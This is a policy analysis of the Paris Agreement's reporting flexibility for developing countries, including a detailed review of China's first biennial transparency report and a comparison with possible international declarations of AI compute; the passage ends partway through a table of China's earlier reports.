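# Reporting flexibility for developing countries under the Paris Agreement, and what it would mean for verifying AI

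## Background: climate reporting and AI verification

The Paris Agreement is a global treaty on climate change. Governments adopted it on 12 December 2015 under the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), and it entered into force on 4 November 2016. Each member country, or "Party", chooses its own target for greenhouse gas emissions and must regularly report its emissions and its progress toward that target. Developing countries may apply looser versions of some reporting rules if they need to because of limited capacity. The treaty's term for this is "flexibility", and China, the world's largest emitter, has used it.

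Computer scientists are discussing a system in which developers of artificial intelligence (AI) would give notice before running the very large computations that produce the most capable models. If an international agreement required states to share this information with one another, some would probably ask for lighter reporting requirements, and the Paris Agreement would be an obvious precedent.

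### Self-chosen targets and compulsory reports

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set legally binding emission limits for developed countries and imposed no new commitments on developing ones. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009, a political agreement without the force of a treaty, let countries make their own pledges, some of which were too vague for others to interpret. The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky, in *Paris Agreement* (2021), describes the Paris Agreement as a middle course between the two. A country must prepare a target, submit a new one every five years and pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting it, but has no legal obligation to meet the target. For that reason, Bodansky writes, the Agreement relies on transparency to hold countries to account.

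The reporting duties are firmer. Under Article 13 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, each Party "shall" regularly report its emissions and the information needed to track progress towards its target. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), an American think tank, treats both reporting and review as binding legal obligations in its April 2025 discussion paper, *The Enhanced Transparency Framework*. The reports also feed into the global stocktake, which assesses every five years whether all countries together are on course.

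The sanction for failing to report is nonetheless weak. Article 15 sets up a compliance committee of experts that must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" manner. According to the UNFCCC's *Message to Parties to the Paris Agreement*, 15 Parties had overdue mandatory reports when the committee closed its 16th meeting. The message urged them to submit the reports without delay. A late or thin report can embarrass a government, but the committee cannot fine it or suspend its rights.

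During the negotiations, developed countries wanted one reporting system for everybody. Many developing countries, including a negotiating group that China and India belong to, argued until the end of the Paris conference for two systems, with the stricter one reserved for developed countries. South Africa warned that transparency could not replace legal force. Negotiators settled on a single reporting and review system, the transparency framework of Article 13, with flexibility built in. Flexibility was one of the concessions that secured a common system, so proposals to remove it would reopen that bargain.

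### One reporting cycle

A cycle starts with the inventory, a country's account of its greenhouse gas emissions and removals by source, gas and year. Officials calculate most of the figures instead of measuring emissions directly. They multiply a quantity of activity, such as the tonnes of coal that power stations burned, by an emission factor, the amount of gas that each tonne releases. For example, burning one million tonnes of coal at a factor of 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of coal would add 2.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the inventory. The accuracy of an inventory therefore depends on the quality of the country's statistics. The methods come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science.

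Decision 18/CMA.1, the transparency rulebook that the Parties adopted in Katowice, Poland, in 2018, contains the detailed requirements. According to the World Resources Institute, a research organisation that has published a guide to the rulebook, the ordinary standard requires annual data on seven gases, starting in 1990 and ending no more than two years before submission. A report filed in 2024 therefore had to include data up to at least 2022. The reporting lag is the time between the end of the period covered and the submission.

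Each country submits its greenhouse gas inventory in its biennial transparency report or alongside it. The report also describes the country's progress towards its national target. Developed countries must also report the financial and technical support they have given to developing countries. Information on adaptation to climate change is recommended for all countries. The first reports were due on 31 December 2024. Least developed countries and small island developing states may report at their own discretion, which is separate from flexibility and much broader.

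Many governments missed that date. C2ES counted 88 reports at the end of 2024 and 100 by 2 April 2025. By June 2025 the total was 103, including 67 from developing countries, according to a UNFCCC official in Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (2025).

The next step is the technical expert review. The UNFCCC secretariat assembles a team from a roster of experts nominated by governments and intergovernmental organisations. Two lead reviewers head the team, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the same team may not review a country twice in a row. The experts may work remotely, meet in one place or visit the country, but a visit is ordinarily required for a country's first report. They should send preliminary questions at least four weeks before the review week, and the country should make every reasonable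 effort to answer requests for information within two weeks. The country then has up to a month to comment on the team's draft review report before the team finalises it.

The reviewers mainly compare the report with the rulebook, but they also consider how the country is implementing its target and identify areas for improvement. They may not make political judgements, assess whether the target is adequate, or review the country's decision to use flexibility. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* reported that review teams completed 50 reviews in 2024 and 2025, drawing on more than 300 experts. More than twice that many reports had arrived by mid-2025.

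In the last step, multilateral consideration, other governments question the country. They can submit written questions through an online portal that opens three months before the session, and the country should make its best efforts to answer at least a month ahead. It then gives a presentation at a UN climate meeting and takes further questions there. Observers may attend, but C2ES notes that only Parties may submit questions. If a country's first report is more than twelve months late, the secretariat still arranges for it to take part, and its other climate reports can serve as the basis for the session.

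The cycle then repeats, with second reports due by 31 December 2026. Colombia filed the first of these on 8 August, according to the UNFCCC secretariat's *Colombia becomes first country to submit its second Biennial Transparency Report* (2026).

### Who counts as a developing country

Flexibility is open only to developing countries, but the Agreement does not define "developing country". Article 1 of the Agreement adopts the definitions in the 1992 convention (UNFCCC) and adds three more, for "Convention", "Conference of the Parties" and "Party". None of these covers the term, and no annex to the Agreement lists the countries that qualify.

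Earlier climate law listed the countries it treated as developed. The list was Annex I of the 1992 convention, and only the countries on it had emission limits under Kyoto. Devpolicy's *How undifferentiated is the Paris Agreement?* (2016) points out that the division depended on whether a country had counted as developed in 1992. This division was clear but became outdated, since South Korea and Singapore have become rich and are still not in Annex I. The Paris negotiators dropped the annexes but kept the terms "developed" and "developing". During the talks, Turkey and several countries with economies in transition tried to be counted as developing, and the conference left the category undefined.

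In practice, a country that wants flexibility claims to be a developing country, for which the Agreement has no test, and claims to need relief because of limited capacity. This need is self-determined, meaning that the country decides and no outside body may judge the decision. As Bodansky explains, the rulebook still limits the relief by specifying which provisions a country may relax and how far. The country must also name its capacity constraints and estimate how long it will take to address them.

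### Compute, FLOP and training runs

For AI, states would most plausibly declare compute, meaning the processing power of AI chips and the amount of calculation done with them. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimals. A training run, the computation that produces an AI model, often lasts weeks or months and uses thousands of chips in one or more data centres.

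The size of a training run follows from four numbers:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of running time

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and achieves 40% of that speed over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Half as many chips running for twice as long would give the same total. If a country declares its chips, other states can therefore work out the most it could train in a given period, but they would need information about the runs themselves to know which models it has trained.

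*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, makes the case for building checks around chips. "Frontier AI" means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. The board notes that even developers cannot reliably establish many properties of their own models by examining how they work inside, let alone prove them to somebody else. Computing hardware is easier to observe. Frontier training needs enormous amounts of it, and the requirement has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The chips sit in large clusters that are hard to hide, and outsiders can count them and measure their performance. Unlike data or algorithms, which anyone can copy, chips are physical goods that a government can withhold. Few companies can assemble them at the necessary scale, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes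 about 90% of the most advanced ones.

These are good reasons to start with chips, but compute is an indirect measure. It indicates how much effort went into a model, but little about what the model can do or what its owner intends. The board also acknowledges that developers may rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction and smuggled chips could escape any count.

### Reporting and verification

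A state reports by giving information about itself, and others verify the report by checking whether it is true and complete. Most agreements include some of both, but the proportions vary widely.

The Paris Agreement is close to the reporting end. Its reviewers are outsiders and may visit the country, but the tasks that the World Resources Institute lists for them do not include measuring emissions independently. They check whether a government has followed the reporting rules, relying largely on information from that government. Article 13 also requires the whole framework to be "non-intrusive" and to respect national sovereignty.

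Arms control relies more on independent checks. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia declared their long-range nuclear missiles and bombers to each other, and each could send inspectors to the other's bases to check the declaration against what was there. Inspectors needed the declarations to know what they should find, but neither side had to rely on the other's declaration alone.

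Agreements on frontier AI between rival powers would need to resemble the second model more than the first. The UN Scientific Advisory Board states that self-reporting does not replace external oversight and verification. But it expects that sophisticated checks built into chips would take a few years to develop and install, and that an incremental approach would have to begin with other techniques, including self-reporting. Verification would depend more on declarations in those early years, so any relaxation of the reporting requirements would matter most while other states had the fewest means of checking.

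### Whether states already owe such declarations

As of December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether any binding international duty to declare compute or training runs exists. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes international notification as a model "currently under discussion". Developers would notify their host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the compute would verify the notification before granting access. The system would initially cover only large training runs. The self-reporting requirements that the board describes as already in place come from the European Union, the United States and China. They apply to AI developers, so they are duties that companies owe to regulators rather than duties that states owe to one another. The board's science brief mentions no binding international duty, but it is not a survey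 of treaty law, so the omission does not prove that none exists.

No known AI agreement has a flexibility clause like the one in the Paris Agreement. The effects of such a clause must therefore be inferred by comparison with Paris, assuming that states have accepted a duty to declare their chips and training runs. The comparison matters most for frontier AI powers, meaning states whose companies or agencies train models at or near the most capable level. The questions are whether such a state could claim the kind of relief that Paris gives developing countries, and what other states could then no longer check.

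## How the flexibility rule works

Flexibility settled a long dispute over whether developing countries should report their emissions under the same rules as developed countries and accept the same outside checks. Governments agreed on the principle in Article 13 of the Paris Agreement in 2015, and an accompanying conference decision named the areas in which flexibility might apply. They set the exact terms three years later in the transparency rulebook, UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018).

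### Separate systems before Paris

The 1992 convention required every country to report, but required more from developed countries. Biniaz (2018) writes in *The Who, What, and When of “Flexibility”* that the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 enshrined two different systems of reporting and review, and that the Cancun Agreements elaborated them a year later. Susan Biniaz was the lead climate lawyer at the US State Department until early 2017, so she knows the talks from the American side. Yu, Abdel-Aziz and colleagues (2020) write from a perspective closer to that of the developing countries in *Understanding the Enhanced Transparency Framework and Its Modalities*. The group, writing in a personal capacity, includes Wang Tian, who was China's lead negotiator on transparency, and Gao Xiang, who had co-facilitated the technical talks on the rulebook.

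Under the old arrangements, as Yu and colleagues describe them, developed countries filed an inventory every year, a biennial report from 2014 and a longer national communication every four years. Developing countries also had to file a national communication every four years and, from 2014, a "biennial update report". They included their inventories in those documents instead of filing one every year. How often they reported depended on the support they received. Their inventories had to cover at least three gases, but only "as appropriate and to the extent possible".

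The outside checks differed as well. Expert teams reviewed the inventories, national communications and biennial reports of developed countries, and other governments then compared these countries' progress towards their 2020 emission targets. This procedure was officially called "international assessment and review". Developing countries went through "international consultation and analysis" instead, in which experts analysed only the update reports and governments held a "facilitative sharing of views". The names of these steps did not include the words "review" or "assessment".

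Developed countries had pressed for a single reporting system since at least the Bali Action Plan of 2007, which opened the negotiations that led to Copenhagen. They wanted only least developed countries and small island developing states to have any flexibility, and argued that nobody could track progress on emissions without comparable reports. Developing countries replied that they lacked the capacity, and that the existing system let them take on reporting duties at their own pace. They also cited the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", under which all countries must act on climate change but developed countries must do more.

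### The bargain in Paris and Katowice

In a joint statement a few months before the Paris conference, the United States and China supported an "enhanced transparency system" with "flexibility to those developing countries that need it in light of their capacities". Biniaz concludes from this wording that there would be one system, and that flexibility would go to developing countries with weak capacity, not to all developing countries as a group. Article 13 repeats the wording almost exactly. Nathaniel Keohane of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, told Firstpost that the breakthrough in Paris came only after the two governments had agreed on a common framework for transparency.

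Governments argued over separate systems again when they negotiated the rulebook, even though they had agreed on the formula. According to Carbon Brief's *COP24*, the choice between one set of rules and the old division between rich and poor came up in every part of the Katowice talks. C2ES's *Outcomes of the U.N. Climate Change Conference in Katowice* reports that China and "some other developing countries" pushed to return to a more divided system and gave up only late in the talks. The word "some" suggests that this was not the common position of the Group of 77, the bloc through which developing countries negotiate at the UN.

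Wang and Gao took a more moderate position in *Reflection and operationalization of the common but differentiated responsibilities*, published in the month of the conference. They expected the system to move towards common and stricter provisions, with differences between developed and developing countries in the near term and more help for developing countries to build capacity.

Both sides compromised. Developing countries gave up their separate system, the milder procedure of consultation and analysis, and a reporting interval that depended on outside support. Developed countries had wanted flexibility only for the poorest and smallest countries, but they accepted that any developing country could claim it, that each country would decide for itself whether to do so, and that reviewers could not contest the decision.

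### Who qualifies, for what and for how long

Negotiators let each developing country decide for itself whether it needed flexibility after they had run out of other ways to select the countries. Biniaz describes three questions they faced: which countries would be eligible, which requirements those countries could relax, and when. Broad answers to all three would in practice have recreated separate systems for developed and developing countries, while narrow answers would have left no room for countries with real difficulties.

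Each developing country decides for itself whether it needs relief from a reporting requirement, because the alternatives, a closed list and a set of criteria, both had problems. A list of least developed countries and small island states would have been simple to apply, but other developing countries also had gaps in their capacity. Biniaz explains that criteria failed partly because each reporting requirement calls for a different capacity, so each would have needed its own test. A country may have good energy statistics, for example, but little data on the gases used in refrigerators. Criteria were also politically difficult because developing countries have long resisted any formal subdivision of their group beyond the two recognised categories.

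Negotiators could limit the consequences by restricting what a country could relax. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI 2016) had mentioned the option of linking the scope of reporting to the type of target a country chose. Since countries choose their own targets, this would have given them some control over their reporting duties as well. An OECD paper instead went through the reporting requirements one at a time and set out how countries with different capacities could meet each of them. The rulebook follows this second approach, and a country must invoke each form of relief separately.

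Negotiators set no final date for using the flexibility. According to Biniaz, this is because a country's capacity is not certain to reach a given level by any particular date.

### Proposals that did not survive

The conference ran from 2 to 15 December 2018, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–15 December 2018* (2018). A draft rulebook that the UNFCCC circulated on 7 December still contained competing options in square brackets. One was a common set of rules with built-in flexibility, and another was separate documents for developed and developing countries. A compromise would have kept a single document with two tracks wherever the requirements differed.

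Several reliefs proposed in that draft were much wider than any in the final text. Countries that needed flexibility could have filed their first report by the end of 2026, or whenever they chose. They could have supplied data that were four years old and used the 1996 inventory methods instead of the 2006 edition. They could also have left out sources or gases for which they lacked the necessary information, with no limit on how much of the inventory they could omit. The adopted version requires all countries to use the 2006 methods and report on energy, industry, agriculture, land use and waste.

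The draft said that a developing country with enough capacity to meet a provision in full "shall do so". The final rulebook dropped this requirement. The change matters less than it appears, because the draft already prohibited reviewers from examining whether a country had the capacity, so nobody could have established a breach. The final rulebook also extended that prohibition to a country's decision to use flexibility. In return, countries must now estimate how long their improvements will take, which the draft's paragraph on flexibility did not require.

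### From Article 13 to the rulebook

Article 13.2 provides flexibility "to those developing country Parties that need it in the light of their ...", and requires the UNFCCC rulebook to reflect it. To qualify, a country must be a developing one and must need the flexibility because of its limited capacity. A wish for secrecy is not a ground for flexibility, but the rulebook has separate confidentiality provisions that any country can use. A country may mark inventory figures as confidential or combine them to protect business and military information, and may give reviewers information that they must not publish.

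Historical responsibility for climate change is not a ground for flexibility either. The draft of 7 December listed common but differentiated responsibilities, in square brackets, among its guiding principles, but the final list omits this principle. Yu and colleagues still argue that Article 13 must reflect the difference between developed and developing countries, because Article 2 applies the principle to the treaty as a whole. This is a fair argument about how to interpret the treaty, but it does not add a second ground to Article 13.2, which mentions only capacities.

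Decision 1/CP.21, which accompanied the Agreement, is worded less carefully. Its paragraph 89 states that developing countries "shall be provided flexibility", which may affect what they report, how often and in how much detail, and how far the review goes. It adds that reviewers' visits to the country could be optional. The condition of need still applies, because the paragraph begins by referring back to Article 13.2, though without that reference it seems to promise flexibility to every developing country. The paragraph leaves the specific forms of flexibility to the rulebook.

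Paragraph 90 sets a limit. All countries except least developed countries and small island states must submit their information at least every two years.

The rulebook begins with principles that can conflict. Paragraph 3 lists flexibility alongside accuracy, completeness, comparability and improvement over time. Countries must also report at least as often and as well as the 1992 convention already required. Paragraph 4 repeats Article 13.2. Under paragraph 5, the rulebook itself specifies the available flexibility, so the list is closed. If a country cannot meet a requirement that has no relaxed version, it has no flexibility to invoke and its report does not meet the rules.

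### Paragraph 6: the claim and its protection

Under the procedure in paragraph 6, the application of a flexibility is "to be self-determined", but the country has three duties, all expressed with the binding word "shall".

A developing country that claims flexibility must clearly indicate which provision it is applying flexibility to, "concisely clarify" its capacity constraints, and give its own estimate of how long it needs to make improvements. One constraint may explain several claims. For example, a country that left refrigerant gases out of its inventory might name paragraph 48, explain that its customs service does not record imports of these gases, and estimate that it will need four years to set up a register.

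Biniaz says the country must explain the constraint but doesn't have to justify using flexibility. Paragraph 6 sets no standard of evidence or minimum length for the explanation, so a "concise" one can be very short.

Under paragraph 6, reviewers may not review a country's decision to apply flexibility or whether it has the capacity to meet the provision in full. Paragraph 149(e) repeats both prohibitions and also bars review of the country's estimated time frames. A reviewer who suspects that a country could easily meet the ordinary rule has no authority to make a finding on that.

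The time frames are estimates of when a country will improve its capacity, and they do not set a date for giving up the relief. Nothing in paragraph 6 obliges a country to keep to its estimate or prevents it from giving a later date in its next report.

According to Yu and colleagues, improvements are conditional on support from developed countries, such as databases, satellite images and training. They cite paragraph 9, under which developing countries "shall" receive support for reporting and for building their capacity. But paragraph 9 does not make the duties in paragraph 6 depend on that support, so a country still has to name the provision, the constraint and a time frame even if no support arrives. It can estimate a time frame that assumes support, and reviewers could not object.

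Paragraphs 7 and 8 encourage countries to improve their reporting but do not enforce improvement. Each country should, to the extent possible, identify areas where its reporting could be better and keep this information up to date. Countries that use flexibility "are encouraged to highlight" the areas related to that flexibility. Reviewers cannot review a country's plans for better reporting, but they may discuss the plans with the country when helping it identify its needs.

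None of these conditions refers to the size of a country's economy or emissions. A large developing country with an experienced statistical service may invoke paragraph 6 on the same terms as a small one if it declares that it needs the flexibility, as China has done.

### The provisions that a country may relax

The UNFCCC rulebook allows flexibility in the following provisions. "kt" stands for kilotonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that puts all greenhouse gases on a common scale. The percentages for insignificant sources are shares of national emissions, excluding land use and forestry.

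| Provision (paragraph) | Ordinary rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Key categories (25) | Identify the categories that make up 95% of the total | Use a threshold no lower than 85% |
| Uncertainty (29) | Estimate it in figures and discuss it for all categories and for the totals; estimate the uncertainty of the trend | At a minimum, discuss it in words for key categories where the data for a calculation are unavailable |
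| Insignificance threshold (32) | Each source below 0.05% or 500 kt, whichever is lower; all such sources together below 0.1% | Each source below 0.1% or 1,000 kt, whichever is lower; all together below 0.2% |
| Quality-control plan (34) | Draw up a plan and name the agency responsible | Encouraged |
| General quality-control procedures (35) | Carry them out and report on them | Encouraged |
| Gases (48) | Seven | Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, plus any of the other four that the national target includes, that an activity under Article 6 of the Agreement covers, or that the country has reported before |
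| Time series (57) | Every year from 1990 | The reference year or period of the target, plus every year from at least 2020 |
| Latest year (58) | No more than two years before submission | Three years before submission |
| Effects of climate policies (85) | Estimate expected and achieved emission reductions, to the extent possible | Encouraged |
| Projections (92) | Report them | Encouraged |
| Period of projections (95) | At least 15 years beyond the next year ending in zero or five | At least to the end of the target |
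| Detail of projections (102) | Full method and coverage | Less detailed method or coverage |
| Form of review (159) | Visit for the first report, for at least two reports in ten years, and in certain other cases | Review from a central location; a visit is encouraged |
| Answers to reviewers (162(c)) | Every reasonable effort to answer within two weeks | Encouraged to answer within three weeks |
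| Comments on the draft review report (162(f)) | Up to one month | Up to three months |
| Answers to other countries (192(c)) | Best efforts to answer at least one month before the session | Up to two weeks before the session |

Half of these sixteen provisions concern the inventory. The others cover policies and projections, the expert review and the questions from other governments. Flexibility does not apply to reporting on a country's progress towards its own target. Every country must still choose indicators for its target, report their latest values and compare them with the starting point.

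Biniaz describes the flexibilities as having "floors", meaning that a country excused from one requirement must meet a lesser one instead. This is accurate for the gases, the time series and the thresholds, but less so for the quality-control plan, the quality-control procedures, the effects of policies and the projections. For those, a country that invokes flexibility is only encouraged to meet the requirement and may report nothing.

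### What the reliefs do to an inventory

Key categories are the sources that matter most to a country's total emissions or their trend. In the simplest version of the test, officials rank all sources by size and add them up from the top until they reach the threshold. Suppose that ten sources account for 40, 20, 15, 10, 5, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1% of emissions. With a 95% threshold, the first seven are key categories. With an 85% threshold, only the first four are. A country should make every effort to use the more accurate recommended methods for its key categories, so the lower threshold lets it use cruder methods for three more sources. All ten sources stay in the inventory in either case.

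The insignificance threshold does remove sources from the figures, because a country may enter "not estimated" for a source that is small enough. For a country that emits 50 million tonnes a year, the relaxed rule raises the limit for a single source from 25 to 50 kt. The percentage sets the limit until national emissions reach one billion tonnes, and the fixed cap applies above that. A country that emits 10 billion tonnes could therefore omit a source of just under 1,000 kt, where the ordinary limit is 500 kt.

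The limit for all omitted sources together has no cap in tonnes, so it grows with a country's total emissions. For a country that emits 10 billion tonnes a year, the flexibility rule raises the limit from 10 million to 20 million tonnes. That is only 0.2% of the country's total, but more than some countries emit in a year.

A country using the flexibility rule can report three gases instead of seven, but it must continue to report any of the other four that it has reported before. Those four are the industrial gases hydrofluorocarbons, perfluorocarbons, sulphur hexafluoride and nitrogen trifluoride. The draft of 7 December instead applied the condition to any gas that was "a significant contributor to national emissions", which somebody would have had to judge, whereas past reporting can be checked against the record.

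Developing countries used to have to estimate carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide only as far as possible, but a country that uses flexibility must now report at least these three gases.

Together, the reliefs for the time series and the latest year can greatly reduce the number of years a country must report. A country that filed its first report at the end of 2024 ordinarily had to cover every year from 1990 to 2022, or 33 years. If its target used 2010 as the reference year and it claimed both reliefs, it could report only 2010, 2020 and 2021. Other governments could compare emissions in 2021 with those in 2010, but they could not see from the inventory how emissions had changed from 2011 to 2019.

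Paragraph 58 also allows the newest figures to be older. A report filed on 31 December 2024 can have data up to 2021, a reporting lag of three years, instead of the two-year lag under the ordinary rule. If the country files its next report on the last permitted day in 2026, its most recent official data will be almost five years old just before then, compared with almost four under the ordinary rule.

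A country that uses the reliefs for uncertainty and quality control still reports its emission figures, but it is harder to know how far to trust them. An estimate of 100 million tonnes with 5% uncertainty supports different conclusions from the same estimate with 30% uncertainty. Under the uncertainty relief, a country may describe the weaknesses of its data in words instead of calculating the uncertainty. Paragraph 29 allows this only if the data needed for the calculation are unavailable, a condition that the other inventory reliefs lack.

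A country can have several kinds of flexibility in reporting its emissions projections. If its latest inventory year is 2022, it would ordinarily project its emissions to 2040. With flexibility, it may stop at the end of its target period (2030, for example), use a simpler method, or submit no projection. This has a limited effect on checking compliance, because paragraph 93 prohibits using projections to assess progress unless the country has chosen one as its baseline.

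Flexibility at the review stage mainly saves time and travel. Reviewers can examine a report from a single central location and may review several countries in one session. A visit requires the country's consent in any case. The longer deadline for comments delays the published review by up to two months, and the longer deadline for written answers gives other governments less time to study them before they meet.

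### Whether frequency is flexible

The rule does not let developing countries in general report less often, though descriptions of it often say it does. Third World Network's *Katowice Update No. 13* (2018), published three days after the conference, listed frequency among the flexibilities in the new rulebook. Yu and colleagues also include it in their general description. The mistake comes from paragraph 89 of the Paris decision, which names frequency, and paragraph 5 of the rulebook, which repeats the word.

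Both paragraphs describe flexibility in general terms, but a country can use it only where a specific provision allows it. None of the sixteen provisions allows a longer interval between reports. Paragraph 90 of the Paris decision makes the two-year cycle binding on all countries outside the two exempt groups, and the rulebook set the same first deadline for all of them, 31 December 2024. The 7 December draft included an option for a later date for countries that needed flexibility, but negotiators removed it. A country that skips a report is therefore late, and weak capacity does not excuse it.

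Developed countries still have to submit inventories more often than developing countries, because of older rules. They already had to submit one every year, and the rulebook requires countries to report at least as often as they did before. Developing countries had no annual requirement, so they can submit an inventory every two years with their biennial transparency report, without claiming flexibility or explaining a constraint. The inventory must still contain separate figures for each year from at least 2020, so the longer interval between reports does not leave recent years blank.

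The choice of review format is the closest the rule comes to flexibility in how often something must happen. A country that always chooses a central review avoids the visits that would otherwise take place at least twice in ten years, but experts still review each of its reports.

Some of the other freedoms that Yu and colleagues list for developing countries are open to all countries. Any country may adapt its inventory arrangements to national circumstances or use national methods that are consistent with the international guidelines. A country that lacks the resources for a more accurate method may use a basic one if it documents why. Reviewers can check whether a country has met the conditions for these freedoms, because paragraph 6 protects only the use of flexibility.

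### The discretion of the poorest and smallest countries

Least developed countries and small island developing states can choose how often to report, or not to report at all. Under paragraph 4 of the decision that adopted the rulebook and paragraph 11 of its annex, they may submit information on inventories, progress towards targets, adaptation and support "at their discretion".

Only countries in two recognised groups have this discretion. They do not have to name a provision, describe a constraint or estimate when they will improve. They can also choose to go through a central review as a group and to appear together when other governments question them. China belongs to neither group, so it has to use paragraph 6 for any relief from the ordinary rules.

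For the poorest and smallest countries, governments agreed on who qualifies but left the amount of reporting open. Other developing countries decide for themselves whether they qualify, but governments fixed how far each provision can be relaxed. These limits make self-determination tolerable to other governments, because a country that claims flexibility without justification must still meet the relaxed rules.

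These limits could change, because the rulebook requires a first review of its own provisions by 2028, based on experience with the reports and reviews. C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026) discusses how governments can update the rules without "reopening sensitive areas of negotiation". A proposal to let experts examine claims of weak capacity would reopen such areas, and so would a proposal to relax the two-year cycle.

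## What China claimed and what it reported

China submitted its *First Biennial Transparency Report on Climate Change* (2024) in December 2024, by the deadline. The report gives national emissions in 2021 as about 14,314 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about 12,999 million tonnes after subtracting the carbon that forests and other land absorbed. In the foreword, the government states that the report "fully complies" with the transparency rulebook. The government could not have claimed this without flexibility, because the inventory covers only three years and omits one of the seven gases.

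### The eight inventory provisions

A table headed "Inventory Flexibility" lists the eight inventory provisions that a developing country may relax. China used the flexibility for seven of them.

| Provision | What China did | Reason given | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key categories | Did not use the flexibility | None needed | None needed |
| Uncertainty | Did not calculate the uncertainty of the trend for key categories | No underlying data | Improve data collection and assess the trend "as appropriate" |
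| Insignificant sources | Left out some uses of sulphur hexafluoride and perfluorocarbons, and some wetland emissions | No basic statistics or literature | Carry out surveys and case studies, then decide whether to report |
| Quality-control plan | Had no plan | "Not involved" | Draw up a plan and name the agency responsible |
| General quality-control procedures | Carried out checks without a plan | "Not involved" | Follow the new plan |
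| Gases | Reported six gases and omitted nitrogen trifluoride | No basic statistics | Build capacity in the relevant industries, then decide whether to report |
| Time series | Reported from 2020 onwards, plus 2005 | No adequate statistics back to 1990 | Improve data collection, then decide whether to report |
| Latest year | Stopped at 2021, three years before submission | Statistics come out too late | Same plan as for the time series |

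China kept to the ordinary 95% threshold for key categories instead of using the relaxed 85% one. In China's ranking of 2021 emissions without land use, the top 48 categories are needed to reach 95% of the total, but the top 26 are enough to pass 85%. China therefore accepted the duty to seek more accurate methods for 22 more categories in that ranking.

China made only narrow use of the flexibility on reporting uncertainty. It calculated the overall uncertainty of all three inventories, and for 2021 the range is 4.2% below to 4.5% above the reported total. It left out the uncertainty of the change between 2005 and 2021, which can't be worked out from the uncertainty of the totals alone. If the same emission factor is too high in both years, both totals are wrong but the percentage change may be nearly right. Without the missing figure, other governments can't tell how far to trust the growth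 rate, even though they know roughly how far to trust each total.

The row on insignificant sources is harder to assess. It lists some uses of sulphur hexafluoride and perfluorocarbons, which experts put at less than 1,000 kt, and nitrous oxide from wetlands. It also lists flooded land, which China did not assess because it had no method. An earlier chapter of China's report lists more omissions, including the transport and storage of captured carbon dioxide, uncontrolled coal fires, some industrial uses of carbonates, and lime and dolomite spread on farmland. The flexibility table does not mention these four, so it does not show whether each falls below the threshold.

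China also states that it covered the key categories "without any omissions". But its ranking includes only sources for which it has figures, so a large source without data would not appear in it.

The quality-control gap is mainly in documentation. The inventory teams checked their data against the original records, compared figures across sectors, and asked ministries and industry associations for comments, but they had no written plan that named the agency responsible. The only reason listed in the table for either quality-control provision is "Not involved", although the rulebook requires a country to describe the capacity constraint behind each claim.

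The gas China omitted, nitrogen trifluoride, is used to make semiconductors and flat screens. The table gives no estimate of the amount emitted.

The two flexibility provisions on reporting years remove the most information. China supplied three annual inventories instead of the usual 33: 2005 (the base year of its target for emissions per unit of economic output), 2020 and 2021. These show that emissions were much higher in 2020 than in 2005, but not how emissions changed in between.

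### Plans without dates

The last column of the flexibility table is headed "Anticipated time frames for improvements", but no row contains a year or a number of years. For four provisions (insignificant sources, gases, the time series and the latest year), China says it will improve its data first and then "determine whether" to report the missing information, so it has not committed to reporting it. A separate inventory improvement plan, which also has no deadlines, includes surveys of ship fuel, rice irrigation and soil carbon.

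The time estimates that the rulebook requires are not binding, so a country risks little by giving one, and "by 2030" would be enough. The missing dates and the missing reasons for the two quality-control provisions make it hard to accept that the report "fully complies". Other governments also have no date against which to measure progress.

China used flexibility outside the inventory as well. In its chapter on progress towards its target, it provides no emissions projections, explaining that it has no official model for making them. It plans to develop models and scenarios with its own resources and international funding, which should strengthen its capacity "over the medium to long term". Later reports will include projections "as appropriate". China has promised that its carbon dioxide emissions will peak before 2030, but other governments cannot tell from the report when or at what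 level it expects them to peak.

China also chose a central review instead of a visit, according to *Introduction of Chinese First BTR and Expert Review*, a set of slides by Gao, Ma and colleagues at two institutes under China's environment ministry. That means China has used flexibility on at least nine of the sixteen provisions that a developing country may relax.

### What the 0.2% allowance means in tonnes

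Applied to China's total for 2021 without land use, the relaxed allowance of 0.2% for all insignificant sources together comes to:

14,314 million tonnes × 0.002 = 28.6 million tonnes

The ordinary allowance of 0.1% would be 14.3 million tonnes, so flexibility doubles the amount.

China's full allowance of 28.6 million tonnes is difficult to use because each source it leaves out must be under 1 million tonnes. China would have to omit at least 29 sources, each just under that limit, and it names far fewer. The allowance is therefore an upper limit, not an estimate of what is missing. Nitrogen trifluoride does not count towards it, because China omitted that gas under a different provision.

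The uncertainty in the emissions that China did report is about 4% in either direction, or more than 500 million tonnes, which is roughly twenty times the whole allowance. The allowance is weak because a country must roughly estimate a source's size before it can call the source insignificant. Where no statistics exist, the estimate comes from expert judgement, as it did for China's sulphur hexafluoride and perfluorocarbons.

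### China's earlier reports

China's first biennial transparency report was more up to date than anything it had filed before. Gao and colleagues list the year of each earlier submission and the year its inventory covered. The last column shows the gap between the two.

| Report | Submitted | Inventory year | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First national communication | 2004 | 1994 | 10 |
| Second national communication | 2012 | 2005 | 7 |
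| First biennial update report | 2017 | 2012 | 5 |
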